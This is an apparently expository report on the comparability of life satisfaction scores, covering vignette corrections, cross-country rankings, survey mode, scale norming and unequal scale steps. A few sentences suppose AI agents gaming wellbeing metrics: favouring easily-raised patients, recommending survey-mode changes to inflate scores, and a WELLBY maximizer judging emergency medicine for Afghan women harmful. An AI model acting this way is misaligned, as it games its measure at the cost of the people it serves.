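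One study used data on 5,606 people aged 50 and over in ten countries. Respondents rated their own lives on a five-point scale from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied", then rated the lives of two imaginary people. John is a 63-year-old widower with heart problems who often thinks about his wife. His grandchildren visit regularly, but he can't afford expensive presents for them. Carry is a 72-year-old widow with arthritis who owns her house, has many friends and takes regular holidays.

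Nearly 80% of Danes thought Carry would be satisfied or very satisfied, compared with less than 40% of French respondents. More than 20% of Danes thought the same of John, compared with less than 10% of respondents in France and Italy.

The statistical model treats each answer as a category on a hidden scale of satisfaction. A person says "satisfied" if the life they are rating falls between two thresholds:

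*τ*₃ < *w* ≤ *τ*₄

The thresholds can differ with country, age, health and other characteristics. Suppose John's life is at 4 on the hidden scale. A Danish woman calls him satisfied, so her *τ*₃ is below 4. An Italian woman calls him neither satisfied nor dissatisfied, so her *τ*₃ is at 4 or above. If both women then call themselves satisfied, the Italian's life must be above 4, but the Dane's could be below it.

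Before the correction, Denmark ranked first and Italy last. Afterward, the Netherlands ranked first and the Czech Republic last. Sweden and France also moved above Denmark, and the difference between Danes and Italians was no longer statistically significant. These rankings hold wealth, health, family contact and other characteristics constant, so they compare similar people in different countries rather than the countries' overall averages.

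Angelini and colleagues also simulated how people would answer if they all used the same thresholds. With Danish thresholds, more than 95% of respondents in every country would be satisfied or very satisfied. Switching to Italian thresholds would lower Poland's share from about 96% to 60%. This effect of scale use is as large as the raw gap between Denmark, where just over 90% were satisfied, and Italy, where just over 60% were.

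The corrected ranking also fits better with the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy: the rank correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.90. This is fairly weak support for the correction, because eight of the ten countries had almost the same index score (0.940 to 0.958), so small differences determine much of the ranking. Also, if the index were the right standard for life satisfaction, there would be little point in surveying people.

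### Do a Dane and an Italian imagine the same John?

The correction depends on two assumptions. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands the described life in the same way. Response consistency means that people rate the imaginary person by the same standard they use for themselves.

The economist Angus Deaton thinks both are doubtful. Respondents may fill in details that the vignette leaves out, and what they add may depend on their own situation. The description of John doesn't mention his friends, his doctors or how safe his pension is. If Danes imagine a better pension than Italians do, they are rating a better life, but the correction will treat their higher ratings as generous scale use and mark Denmark down too far.

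Angelini and colleagues reply that vignette ratings don't follow the quality of the welfare state. For example, twice as many Czechs as Swedes thought John was satisfied. This is decent evidence against the pension explanation, but Czechs and Swedes may imagine different lives for John for other reasons.

Their formal tests are also weaker than they look. In every country, at least 89% of respondents ranked John and Carry in line with the overall ordering. But if Danes imagined better pensions for both, they would still rank Carry above John, so this test would miss the difference. The researchers also estimated the model separately for Protestant, Catholic and formerly communist countries and got similar results. This would catch differences in interpretation between those groups, but not between Danes and Swedes, who are in the same group.

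To test response consistency, the researchers looked at people who resembled John. If people use one standard for everybody, someone in John's position should give himself the same rating he gives John. The correlation between the two ratings rose from 0.09 to 0.80 as the researchers narrowed the sample from older men in general to widowed men with grandchildren and middling wealth. However, the final group was very small, and a high correlation doesn't show that the ratings were equal. If every widower rated himself one category above his rating of John, the correlation would be perfect even though response consistency was false.

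Vignettes have done better where researchers could check the corrected answers against facts. In a study of drinking that Angelini and colleagues cite, the correction brought people's ratings of their own drinking closer to the number of drinks they reported, but researchers have no similar count for life satisfaction.

The most serious problem is probably that people appear to fill in vignettes from their own lives. If satisfied people imagine a more satisfied John, the correction treats part of their real satisfaction as generous scale use and removes it. The true gap between Denmark and Italy may therefore lie between the raw gap and the corrected one. Vignettes are good evidence that the raw ranking of countries is unreliable, but they don't provide a trustworthy replacement.

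### Comparability in the pilot

The Happier Lives Institute also tried several of these methods in a pilot with 128 respondents. The sample was too small to estimate how scale use differs between groups, but large enough to learn which questions people can answer sensibly.

Half of the respondents rated three existing vignettes by a researcher named Montgomery, which mostly give outward facts such as income, marriage and back pain. About 22% of this group didn't put the three lives in the intended order. The other half rated new vignettes that said more about how the person felt. One described a woman who is generally happy and enjoys a new relationship but finds her job meaningless. All 64 people who rated the new vignettes put the lives in the intended order.

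This suggests that people agree more about a life when they know how it feels to live it. But a vignette containing the words "generally happy" nearly gives away the answer. Correct ordering is also an easy standard to meet, as the tests on John and Carry showed.

Montgomery used vignettes to argue that women rate lives more leniently than men, which would help explain why women report higher satisfaction despite doing worse on many objective measures. Benjamin and colleagues found no significant difference between men's and women's shifters or stretchers. The two studies used different questions and samples, so each could be right about its own questions and sample. But someone who corrected women's scores downward based on the vignettes alone might remove a real difference in satisfaction.

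The pilot also asked people what number of friends, income and height would count as 0, 5 and 10. On average, they said that 10 out of 10 for friends meant about 26 friends, but answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 27. The differences didn't seem to depend on how many friends people had themselves. This is mildly encouraging, since random differences in scale use would produce the same pattern.

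When asked what a 10 on the life satisfaction scale meant, 42% of people said the most satisfied they personally could become, and 34% said the most satisfied any human could possibly be. The two groups' average scores were not very different, although the second group would be expected to score themselves lower because their standard is higher. The sample may have been too small to detect the effect. Or perhaps people don't think about the endpoints until a researcher asks about them, in which case their answers are weak evidence of how they chose their scores.

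### When the differences average out

Given the standard deviation that Benjamin and colleagues found, chance differences in shifters would typically move the average of 10,000 people by less than 0.1 points out of 100. A larger sample would not shrink the 3.3-point gap in scale use between the most and least religious people.

Stretchers can cause trouble even within one population, because people with large stretchers have more influence on the average. The error in the average is the covariance between people's stretchers and their wellbeing:

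mean of *r* − mean of *w* = Cov(*β*, *w*)

In the American sample, the raw average for life satisfaction was about 1 point out of 100 too low, which is too small an error to matter for most purposes.

Randomization tends to balance scale use between a trial's arms, but the estimated effect still depends on how the people who benefit use the scale. Suppose a therapy improves Anna's life by two points on the average respondent's scale and does nothing for Peter. Her score rises by three, so the average measured gain for the two of them is 1.5. If the therapy instead improves Peter's life by two points and does nothing for Anna, his score rises by one and the average measured gain is 0.5. The measured effect is three times as large in the first case, although the therapy does the same amount of good in both.

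Asking calibration questions after treatment would reveal a general change in how people use the scale, such as rating everything more highly, but it would miss the effect of a course that made people rate only their own lives more generously.

Constant differences don't cancel in decisions about extending lives, so someone whose shifter is one standard deviation above the average is credited with about 0.8 extra points a year, or 24 WELLBYs over 30 years. These errors balance out if the people saved have an average shifter of zero, but not if one programme saves lives in a country where people answer like Danes and another in a country where they answer like Italians.

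An AI agent that looked for patients whose scores are easy to raise would find some among the unemployed. According to the American estimates, the same improvement would look about 13% larger for them than for full-time workers, because they spread their answers more widely. The agent would favour them only for that reason, though some people would welcome more help for the unemployed.

Monitoring one district's average over time is much safer, because the persistent part of the shifter cancels out if similar people answer each time. Over a median of seven weeks, about 55% of the variation in people's shifters and nearly 90% of the variation in their stretchers persisted. The variation that doesn't persist mostly averages out across respondents, unless scale norming has affected the whole district.

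## Comparisons across countries, cultures and time

The best-known comparison of wellbeing scores is the World Happiness Report's annual ranking of countries. The latest ranking, in *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), averages answers to the Cantril ladder from 2023 to 2025, with about 1,000 interviews a year in a typical country. Finland comes first of 147 countries with 7.76, and Afghanistan last with 1.45.

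Most countries are much closer together than that. The middle 107 span only 2.4 points, so a small change in score can move a country many places. Jamaica is 49th, but its true rank could be anywhere from 30th to 73rd. That range accounts only for sampling error and assumes Jamaicans and Finns use the ladder the same way.

### How much living conditions explain

Helliwell and colleagues try to predict each country's average ladder score from six factors: income per person, healthy life expectancy, having someone to count on, freedom to make choices, generosity and perceived corruption. Together these explain 76% of the variation across countries and years. With the other factors held constant, doubling income per person goes with a score about 0.2 points higher. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of people who have someone to count on goes with a score about 0.28 points higher.

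With 76% of the variation explained, the typical error in predicting a country's score is still about half as large as the typical difference between countries. Some of the errors follow a regional pattern. Latin American countries score about half a point higher than predicted from their conditions. East Asian countries score slightly lower than predicted, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

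There are at least three possible reasons for the Latin American half point. Life there may be better in ways the six factors miss, such as closer families. Latin Americans may give a higher number to the same life. Or they may have different ideals and so judge their lives by a different standard. An analyst should count the half point in full if the lives are better and subtract it if only the numbers are higher. If the ideals differ, the right answer depends on one's theory of wellbeing.

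Data on emotions give some support to the first explanation. Six of the ten countries where people report positive emotions most often are in Latin America. Respondents answer yes or no to questions about things like laughter and enjoyment on the previous day, so a tendency to choose high numbers on a scale can't explain the result, though a habit of presenting oneself as cheerful could.

### Why equally good lives might get different scores

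People in some cultures may avoid the ends of a scale. If everyone in a country moved their answer a fifth of the way towards 5, a true average of 7 would become 6.6 and a true average of 3 would become 3.4. This makes happy countries look worse and unhappy countries look better, so it would make the gap between Finland and Afghanistan look smaller than it is. This habit alone is also unlikely to explain large differences. Costa Rica scores 7.4 and Japan 6.1. If Japanese lives were as good as Costa Rican ones, Japanese respondents would have to move their answers more than halfway towards 5 to produce that gap.

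Modesty would lower all of a country's scores, including the low ones. Someone who thinks it rude to boast might say 6 to an interviewer and 7 in private. *Happy just because*, a study of life satisfaction in three Indigenous societies, warns that culture shapes how people express happiness, but how much is hard to say. The East Asian result suggests a rough limit on the effect of modesty. If modesty lowered scores there by a full point, some advantage not among the six factors would have to raise them by nearly as much. A better test would be to randomly assign people in several countries to answer either an interviewer or a private online form, then check whether the difference between the two is larger where modesty matters more.

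Translation can shift scores as well. When the sociologist Ruut Veenhoven asked people to rate verbal labels from 0 to 10, Dutch participants rated "very happy" at 9.0 and English participants rated it at 8.6. This difference matters for surveys that offer a choice of phrases, and probably matters less for the ladder, which has words only at its ends. Translators also have to find a word for "satisfied". In Austria, some people took the German word *zufrieden* to mean contentment with material or visible achievements, while others took it to mean a modest kind of happiness. Translators can't expect to find exact equivalents in other languages for words that speakers of the same language understand so differently.

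People may also compare themselves with those around them. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* (Fabian, 2021) describes an experiment in which people rated their health relative to "perfect health". Unless the question specified an age, they took this to mean something between perfect health for a 20-year-old and perfect health for someone their own age. An 80-year-old and a 40-year-old who both answer 8 are therefore probably not equally healthy.

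The same could partly happen with countries. If people compared themselves only with their compatriots, every country would have roughly the same average, because people above the typical level in their country would be offset by people below it. A gap of more than six points between Finland and Afghanistan rules this out. But people probably still compare themselves partly with their compatriots, which would make the gaps between countries look smaller than they are.

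Even people who use the scale in the same way can want different scores. Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024), in *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, reanalysed two large studies of how satisfied people would ideally be, with respondents from 61 countries. They conclude that aiming for the maximum is typical of societies that are Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD), and less typical of others. When a researcher asked one Japanese adult whether he was happy, he replied that he had never thought about it. In many places people may care as much about meaning, harmony or spirituality as about happiness.

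Suppose a woman in Osaka rates her life satisfaction at 7 out of 10 and wants to be at 7, while a woman in Boston is at 8 and wants to be at 10. The woman in Boston has the higher score, but the woman in Osaka is closer to the life she wants. Calibration questions can't settle which of them is better off, because both have used the scale correctly. *Relational Well‐Being in Non‐WEIRD Societies* raises a related concern, that comparisons based on life satisfaction may be distorted where people think of happiness as something they share with others. A system that tried to bring everyone to 10 would push the woman in Osaka past the level she wants, perhaps in a way that harms her family.

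Stated ideals can suffer from the same bias as stated satisfaction, since people may be showing modesty when they say they would be content with a 7. Krys and colleagues suggest that happiness became so important in northwestern Europe because the Gulf Stream gave the region a mild climate and made life there fairly secure. This explanation is speculative, since the region differs from the rest of the world in many other ways, but their main finding doesn't depend on it.

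### Money, the ladder and small societies

The ladder's wording may exaggerate how much money matters. In the UK experiment described earlier, the ladder made people think of power and wealth, and it tied their scores more closely to their sense of social rank. The standardized coefficient linking the two was 0.54 for the original ladder, 0.43 without the ladder image, and 0.31 when the top of the scale was "the happiest life".

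The choice of survey question can change the conclusion of a comparison between countries. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) compared Gallup's ladder scores with the latest round of the World Values Survey, which asks about life satisfaction. For the same countries, average scores were 1.0 point higher in the World Values Survey. The two surveys gave similar results for rich countries, so most of the gap came from poorer ones. Gallup's scores rose steeply with income, while the World Values Survey showed no significant relationship between income and satisfaction.

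The difference in wording is probably only part of the reason. The World Values Survey covers only 40% of Gallup's countries, and an unusual selection of countries could hide a relationship with income. In earlier rounds the gap between the surveys was smaller, at 0.3 to 0.6 points. Still, someone would conclude that a country needs to be rich for its people to report good lives if they relied on the ladder, but not if they relied on the World Values Survey.

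Galbraith and colleagues also collected new data from places that international polls mostly miss. They interviewed 2,966 people in Indigenous and local communities that live mainly by farming, fishing, herding or foraging, at 19 sites on five continents. Only 64% of households had received any cash during the study period. The researchers therefore estimated incomes from the market value of people's possessions, and at most sites the estimate was below $1,000 a year per person. Average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10. The lowest site average was 5.1, and four sites averaged more than 8, higher than any country in the World Happiness Report.

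People who rarely use numerical scales still seem to have given meaningful answers. Answers were similar in communities with and without visual aids or worked examples. Respondents also didn't cluster at the top, middle and bottom of the scale, as people who are unsure how to use it sometimes do.

Differences between communities in how people answer are harder to rule out. Wealth explained only about 5% of the variation in individual satisfaction, but wealth and village together explained 35%. Some villages may have stronger friendships, better relations with nature or less crime. They may also have had a friendlier interviewer, a more positive translation or a custom of not complaining to visitors. The statistics can't separate these explanations.

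The researchers also chose the sites to study local knowledge of climate change, so the sites aren't a random sample of small societies. Other results are mixed. *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People* cites field studies that found high satisfaction among Inuit, Maasai and Amish people, with the most traditional Maasai group the most satisfied. But the three societies in *Happy just because* scored only slightly above neutral. Respondents there often gave no detailed reason for their answers, especially when they were satisfied.

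These studies are good evidence that people with very little money can report high satisfaction. They are weaker evidence about how these communities compare with countries in the Gallup data, because the Gallup respondents answered a different question. Asking both questions at the same sites would show how much of the gap comes from Gallup's ladder question.

The answer would matter a lot to anyone who uses scores to value longer lives. With a neutral point of 2, an extra year is worth 2.5 WELLBYs to someone at 4.5, about the national average for India on the ladder, and 6 WELLBYs to someone at 8 in one of the most satisfied villages. An analyst who applied a national ladder score to such a village could undervalue its residents' survival by more than half.

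### Young people by telephone and online

How people take a survey can matter as much as what it asks. *Declining Youth Well-being in 167 UN Countries* (Blanchflower, 2025) used data from the Global Flourishing Study, which surveyed people in 22 countries. In 14 of them, some people answered by telephone and others online. When these 14 countries were pooled, wellbeing fell with age in the telephone sample but rose with age in the online sample on five positive measures, including the ladder, life satisfaction and happiness.

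The choice of question made a difference too. The table gives the number of countries where people aged 18 to 24 did significantly worse than older adults:

| Measure | Online (22 countries) | Telephone (14 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| Cantril ladder | 8 or 9 | 0 |
| Loneliness | 17 | 5 |
| Feeling down, depressed or hopeless | 16 | 7 |

The text gives both 8 and 9 for the ladder. Either way, a researcher who asked only the ladder question, by telephone, would find no sign that young people were doing badly, while one who asked about loneliness online would find signs of it almost everywhere.

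In a European telephone survey from 2023, the same people answered every question, which isolates the effect of what was asked. Young people were happier than older people in 12 countries and less happy in one. But they were more depressed or anxious in 19 countries and calmer in only one. Young people may have more good feelings and more bad ones, or they may find it easier to admit to anxiety than to unhappiness.

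Blanchflower thinks the online answers are closer to the truth. Earlier studies found that people report better mental health to an interviewer than on a form they complete alone, and many anxious young people avoid answering the phone. This is plausible, but the Global Flourishing Study didn't randomly assign people to a survey method. In Brazil, people under 25 made up 5% of the telephone sample and 21% of the online sample. Across the 14 countries, online respondents were also more educated and more likely to live in cities. Differences between the two groups, rather than the survey method, may explain their different answers.

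In an online survey of mental health, young people scored significantly lower than older people in 167 of the UN's 193 member states. This result needs particular caution because the countries include Kiribati, with 21 respondents, and Liechtenstein, with 25. Also, about half of Africans have never used the internet, so online samples there can't represent young people in general.

The World Happiness Report is much more positive about young people. Helliwell and colleagues report that people under 25 are happier now than in 2006–2010 in 85 of 136 countries. This doesn't strictly contradict Blanchflower's result, since young people could be happier than they used to be and still less happy than their parents. But Gallup's data, which interviewers collect by telephone and face to face, show young people scoring higher on the ladder than older people in most countries.

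The evidence for English-speaking countries is much stronger because it doesn't depend on the survey method. In Gallup's data, the scores of people under 25 in the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have fallen by an average of 0.86 points. Blanchflower found a decline among young Americans in telephone, online and face-to-face surveys. The suicide rate among American males aged 15 to 24 also rose, from 19.4 per 100,000 in 2015 to 23.8 in 2021, which a change in how people answer questionnaires can't explain.

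An AI system that monitored youth wellbeing would need data on how each survey was conducted. If a statistics office moved its survey from the telephone to the web, scores could drop because of the change in method, and the system might wrongly report a mental health crisis. A system rewarded for raising young people's scores would have an incentive to recommend moving surveys from the web to the telephone.

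### Whether an 8 stays an 8

Comparisons over time avoid many cultural differences because the same population answers each time. Their main weakness is scale norming. Someone whose life improves from year to year might keep answering 8 because their standard for an 8 has risen.

Fabian used two surveys, one of 278 master's students and one of 1,050 Australians, to look for changes in how people use the life satisfaction scale over time. Respondents drew a line showing their life satisfaction over the past ten years, rated their satisfaction now from 1 to 10, and said what rating they would have given ten years ago. If the line climbs steeply but the two ratings are the same, the person may be using the numbers differently. Faulty memory is a less convincing explanation than usual because it should affect both the line and the old rating.

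About 6% of respondents drew a large change but reported little or no change in their ratings. Another 7% drew a line that went in the opposite direction from their ratings. Together, the two groups made up 13.6% of the sample. Fabian describes their answers as consistent with scale norming, not as proof of it.

Careless answers could easily account for many of these cases. Someone who clicks at random will often draw a rising line and report falling satisfaction. Fabian thinks there are too many such cases for carelessness to be a likely explanation, but one careless respondent in 14 would not be unusual for an online survey. The students' averages are more worrying. Their lines rose by 2.6 points and their ratings by only 1.2, so more than half of the improvement they drew didn't appear in their ratings. In the Australian sample, which was representative by age, gender and location, both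 changes were small, at 0.3 and 0.1.

A study of migrants from Tonga to New Zealand, by Stillman and colleagues, is often cited as an example of scale norming. New Zealand holds a lottery for visas, and about 10% of applicants win. Since winning is random, the losers show roughly how the winners would have fared at home. Two to five years later, both groups placed themselves on a ten-step ladder from the poorest people to the rich. The winners typically had higher real incomes by then, but they placed themselves no higher than the losers did, even though they said they were 0.75 steps higher than when they lived in Tonga.

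The winners seem to have changed their idea of what "rich" means after they moved. That may not be a mistake, because a question about poor and rich people leads respondents to compare themselves with their neighbours, who are richer in New Zealand. The ladder also measured wealth, not life satisfaction, so the 0.75 steps can't be used to estimate scale norming in wellbeing surveys.

The migrants' memories may be wrong as well. In an experiment by the psychologist Michael Ross, students took a study skills course that had no effect on their skills. Students who rated themselves 6 out of 10 both before and after the course remembered having started at 4, because they assumed it had helped. People who have moved to another country for a better life have even more reason to remember their old life as worse than it was.

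Medical researchers have studied the same problem for longer, because patients often change their standards during an illness. A review of 19 studies found that these shifts were common but generally small, and went in different directions. A small shift probably won't reverse a large change in a country's average, but it could easily distort a comparison of two treatments if only one of them changes patients' standards.

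Scale norming might also explain why no country averages more than 8. Fabian points out that a person who already answers 8 has little room to report further progress, and may start using the numbers more strictly to leave some. The four small societies with averages above 8 show that 8 isn't a fixed limit. But if people's standards rise with their living conditions, progress would look smaller than it is, and if their standards fall during a war, some of the harm would be hidden.

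### What people say after answering 9

High scores can be misleading even when nobody's standards change. In 2012, researchers in Austria interviewed 500 people for about 45 minutes each on the good and bad things in their lives, then asked them to rate their life satisfaction from 1 to 10. The average was 8.54, and 59% chose 9 or 10.

The interviews were often much less cheerful than the scores. People who chose 10 described unemployment, alcoholism, money problems and the deaths of relatives. A woman who gave her life a 10 said that looking after a small child while working left her completely exhausted, and that she still regretted becoming a mother again. Outside raters who read the transcripts gave the same lives an average score of 7.71. Their score was lower than the person's own in 56% of cases and higher in 17%.

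These results don't show that the participants were wrong. The outside raters hardly agreed with each other. Their life satisfaction scores for the same interview had a correlation of only 0.16, lower than the 0.29 correlation between their scores and the participants' own. People may also talk more about problems than about ordinary pleasures when an interviewer asks about their lives, and a woman who is exhausted can still be satisfied with her life.

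A high average doesn't mean that most people feel wonderful. Some participants who gave high scores seemed to mean that they were coping, or that their troubles were no worse than other people's. If the habit of counting "coping" as a 9 is more common in Austria than in France, the two countries' averages will differ for that reason alone. A comparison of Austria this year with Austria last year would be much less affected.

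### The case for comparability

Still, scores respond to living conditions in ways that would be hard to explain if they mostly reflected cultural habit. Afghanistan's average has fallen by almost 2.7 points since the 2013 report. Eight countries have lost more than a point since 2006–2010, most of them in or near major conflict zones. Within countries, people who are clearly disadvantaged also give lower scores. In the American calibration survey, for example, unemployed people were less satisfied than similar people with jobs, even after the correction for scale use.

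Helliwell and colleagues found that the effects of the six factors stayed similar when they gave each country its own fixed level, so that the analysis relied on changes within countries. A permanent national habit of answering high or low can't produce that result, because it cancels out.

Four of the six factors come from the same people as the ladder scores, so cheerful respondents might report both good lives and honest governments. The researchers therefore split each country's sample in half at random and used one half's answers on those factors to predict the other half's ladder scores. The estimated effects fell by less than 6%. This deals with individual mood, but a cheerful national culture would affect both halves.

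Migrants provide another test. If people learned to use the scale in childhood and never changed how they used it, immigrants in Finland would keep answering as people do in their countries of birth. The 2018 World Happiness Report ranked countries once by the scores of people born there and once by the scores of immigrants, and the two rankings were essentially the same. In the 20 happiest countries, people born there scored only about 0.2 points higher than immigrants.

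This is strong evidence that national differences don't come only from upbringing or language. It is less conclusive about how people use the scale, because immigrants might adopt local ways of answering as they gain access to local wages and hospitals. Migrants are also unusual people, and their country of origin still had some effect on their scores.

### Which comparisons are safe

Gaps of several points between countries very likely reflect real differences, as long as people answered the same question in the same way. Differences in modesty or translation would have to be extraordinary to explain the whole gap between Finland and Afghanistan. Gaps of less than about a point are much more doubtful. Changing the question moved averages by a whole point in the surveys that Galbraith and colleagues compared, and earlier vignette corrections removed Denmark's lead over Italy. Denmark leads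 Italy by about one point in the current ranking, and Costa Rica leads the US by 0.6. Neither gap is a good reason for the lower-ranked country's government to copy the other country's policies.

Large changes in life satisfaction within one country are safer to interpret than differences between countries. An aid agency that had already chosen its projects by medical need could reasonably use such changes as a check, and investigate if scores fell by half a point in a region it was trying to help. It would have to keep the question, language and survey method the same.

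Comparing the size of gains in different countries also depends on how widely people in each country spread their answers across the scale. If one programme raises scores by 0.4 points in Kenya and another raises them by 0.3 points in Japan, differences in spread could entirely determine the ranking. A much larger difference, such as 0.9 against 0.1, would be reasonable evidence that the first programme helps more, but not that it helps nine times as much.

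Comparisons that depend on a country's absolute level of life satisfaction are the least safe. The average for Afghan women has now fallen to 1.26, which is above where people in Ghana and Kenya put the neutral point but more than a point below where people in Brazil, China and the UK put it. Such low scores are a very good reason to improve these women's lives, but they are very weak evidence that the women would be better off dead. An AI agent that maximized WELLBYs could nonetheless treat emergency medicine for them as harmful because people in some other countries put the neutral point above their average score.

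## Reanalyses: which published results survive unequal steps on the scale

The steps on the life satisfaction scale could be unequal even if everyone used it the same way, and calibration questions wouldn't reveal this. Researchers have therefore reanalyzed published results to see which depend on equal steps.

### Two policies on four scales

Policy A moves one person from 2 to 4, and policy B moves another from 7 to 8.5. If the steps are equal, A is 1.33 times as good as B. The answer changes if true wellbeing is a curved function of the reported score *r*:

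| True wellbeing | Gain from A | Gain from B | A's gain divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| 10(*r*/10)^1.2 | 1.88 | 1.71 | 1.10 |
| *r*²/10 | 1.20 | 2.33 | 0.52 |
| 10 − (10 − *r*)²/10 | 2.80 | 0.68 | 4.15 |

The second curve bends only slightly, but it removes most of A's lead. The third, hand-picked to produce a reversal, makes each step bigger than the one below it and puts B well ahead. The fourth is just as uneven as the third, but its big steps are at the bottom of the scale, which makes A more than four times as good as B.

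On all four scales, a higher answer always means a better life. The answers alone therefore can't tell an analyst which scale is right.

### Bond and Lang's objection

The economists Bond and Lang (2019) turned this worry into a general objection to happiness research in *The sad truth about happiness scales*. If the steps may be unequal, stretching the scale in a suitable way can almost always reverse which of two groups has the higher average.

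If everyone in one town answers 6, and in another town half the people answer 2 and half answer 9, the first town has the higher average answer, 6 to 5.5. But if true wellbeing is *r*²/10, where *r* is a person's answer, the second town has the higher average wellbeing, 4.25 to 3.6.

The reversal is possible because the second town has more low scores and more high scores than the first, and stretching the top of the scale gives the high scores more weight. If the second town's answers were instead half 5s and half 6s, nobody there would score above anyone in the first town, so no stretching could put it ahead.

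In general, a reversal is impossible if, at every score, one group has no more people at or below that score than the other group has. The same test works for a regression, which estimates the effect of something like unemployment while holding other things constant. The analyst runs a separate regression at each cut-off from 0 to 9, to see how unemployment changes the chance of scoring at or below it. The effect on average wellbeing is then:

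effect = −Σ Δₖ*b*ₖ

Δₖ is the size of the step from *k* to *k* + 1, and *b*ₖ is the effect on the chance of scoring *k* or lower. Every step has a positive size, so if all ten *b*ₖ have the same sign, the overall effect keeps its sign however uneven the steps are.

Few comparisons pass this test because, as Bond and Lang point out, the distributions of two groups almost always cross somewhere in large samples. In a 2018 appendix, they re-examined nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness, and the idea that happiness is U-shaped over a lifetime. They couldn't establish any of the nine without making assumptions about how happiness is distributed.

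They also worry that people who give the same answer may not be equally happy. Happiness has no obvious upper limit, so one person who answers 10 could be far happier than another. Kaiser and Lepinteur, whose work is described below, checked for such differences by collecting both whole-number answers and answers on a continuous scale. The two gave nearly identical regression results. This is reassuring about differences hidden by rounding, such as between 6.6 and 7.4, but a continuous scale that stops at 10 can't show how far above 10 someone might be.

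Bond and Lang's mathematics is correct, but it allows any stretching of the scale that keeps the scores in order, including one where the step from 6 to 7 is a thousand times as large as the step from 5 to 6. How much their objection matters depends on how people use the scale.

### Why people might keep the steps equal

Plant (2024), in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*, argues that people who want others to understand them will use equal steps. Respondents can't ask each other what a 7 means, so they are like two strangers who have to meet in New York but can't communicate. Each stranger does best by going wherever the other is most likely to go. When the economist Thomas Schelling gave his students this problem, they most often chose noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station.

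Plant thinks people would expect each other to use equal steps on a numerical scale, because they already do so for height and weight. Someone who stretched the top of the scale without saying so couldn't expect others to guess by how much. Plant thinks the obvious endpoints are the realistic limits of human happiness, since a scale that stopped short of them would put everyone past its end into the last step.

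This is a good reason to think equal steps are the most common choice. The argument about endpoints is less convincing, because respondents in the Happier Lives Institute's pilot disagreed about what a 10 means. People also answer within seconds, so they may intend to use equal steps but fail to.

Plant also cites some evidence that the steps are roughly equal. When the economist Andrew Oswald asked people to rate how tall they were, the ratings rose almost linearly with their measured height. Another study found that people's reported feelings changed by about the same amount from one week to the next whether they were happy or unhappy. If the top steps were much bigger than the others, happy people's scores should barely move. This inference holds only if real moods vary equally at every level, which is plausible but hard to check.

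Workers' satisfaction scores also predict quitting in a nearly linear way. That supports equal steps only if real dissatisfaction has a linear effect on quitting too. The effect isn't linear for someone who puts up with a mediocre job for years and leaves when it becomes unbearable.

### How people space the numbers

The most direct evidence comes from Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*. They measure unevenness with an index:

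*C* = SD(Δ) / max SD(Δ)

SD(Δ) is the standard deviation of the step sizes, and max SD(Δ) is its largest possible value. The index is 0 if all steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale. In the example, the slightly bent curve has an index of about 0.05, and the two strongly bent curves each have an index of about 0.19.

In April 2026, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 adults in the US and the UK how satisfied they were with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. Respondents then placed a marker on a line for each number, spacing the markers to match how they had understood the scale. The markers for 0 and 10 were fixed, and the others started in random positions. Respondents first had to reproduce an uneven pattern to show that they understood the task. If someone's markers were almost evenly spaced, the researchers asked whether they had meant the steps to be equal, and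 counted the spacing as perfectly linear if they said yes.

Among the 883 people who passed the checks, the average index was 0.174. About 36% said they wanted equal steps, roughly another third had an index below 0.2, and very few had one above 0.5. Three other methods mostly gave lower figures. In one, a random group of respondents were told to treat the steps as equal, and comparing their answers with everyone else's gave an index of 0.119. Ratings of height gave about 0.14, and ratings of weight gave 0.17 to 0.24.

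Kaiser and Lepinteur call these departures mild and treat an index of 0.15 to 0.20 as plausible. "Mild" may be a little generous, because a scale on which one of the ten steps is worth nothing and the other nine are equal has an index of only 0.11. On the other hand, careless respondents probably raised the average, since markers left in their random starting positions would score about 0.3.

The steps are also likely to be more even when averaged over a large group than they are for a typical individual, because which steps were wide and which were narrow varied from person to person without much of a pattern. If Peter has a wide step from 3 to 4 and Anna has a narrow one, the two partly cancel in an average.

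The plausible range includes both the third curve in the example, where B wins, and the fourth, where A wins by a factor of four. The index measures how uneven the steps are but not where the big ones are, and the experiment couldn't establish the exact shape of people's scales. An index well below 0.19 can be enough to overturn A's lead. If the steps from 2 to 4 are each about 15% smaller than average and the step from 7 to 8 is about 16% larger, the two policies are almost exactly level, and the index is only 0.03.

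### Which published results hold up

Kaiser and Lepinteur then replicated over 40,000 estimates from more than 80 papers. Most of the estimates came from 73 papers on wellbeing that leading economics journals published between 2010 and 2025. For each estimate, they looked for the least uneven scale that would overturn it.

| Change in the result | With a plausible stretching | With any stretching |
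|---|---|---|
| Any estimate changes sign | 25% | 60% |
| A significant main estimate loses significance | 15% | 24% |
| A non-significant main estimate becomes significant | 30% | 60% |

The 25% figure overstates the risk to the papers' main results. About 81% of the estimates were for control variables that the original papers didn't print, and many of those were close to zero. Plausible stretching of the scale reversed almost none of the main estimates that were significant at the 5% level. These figures also describe a worst case, because the researchers searched for a scale that would reverse each estimate, and a single real scale would reverse far fewer.

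Estimates based on natural experiments, trials or policy reforms were about 9 percentage points less likely to be reversible than other estimates of equal statistical strength. This is good news for charities that rely on randomized trials.

Some stretching of the response scale could reverse 41% of the wellbeing estimates in the top five economics journals, compared with 56% of estimates for attitudes to risk and 58% for trust. Economists who dismiss happiness research because of Bond and Lang's objection should therefore be at least as sceptical of surveys about trust.

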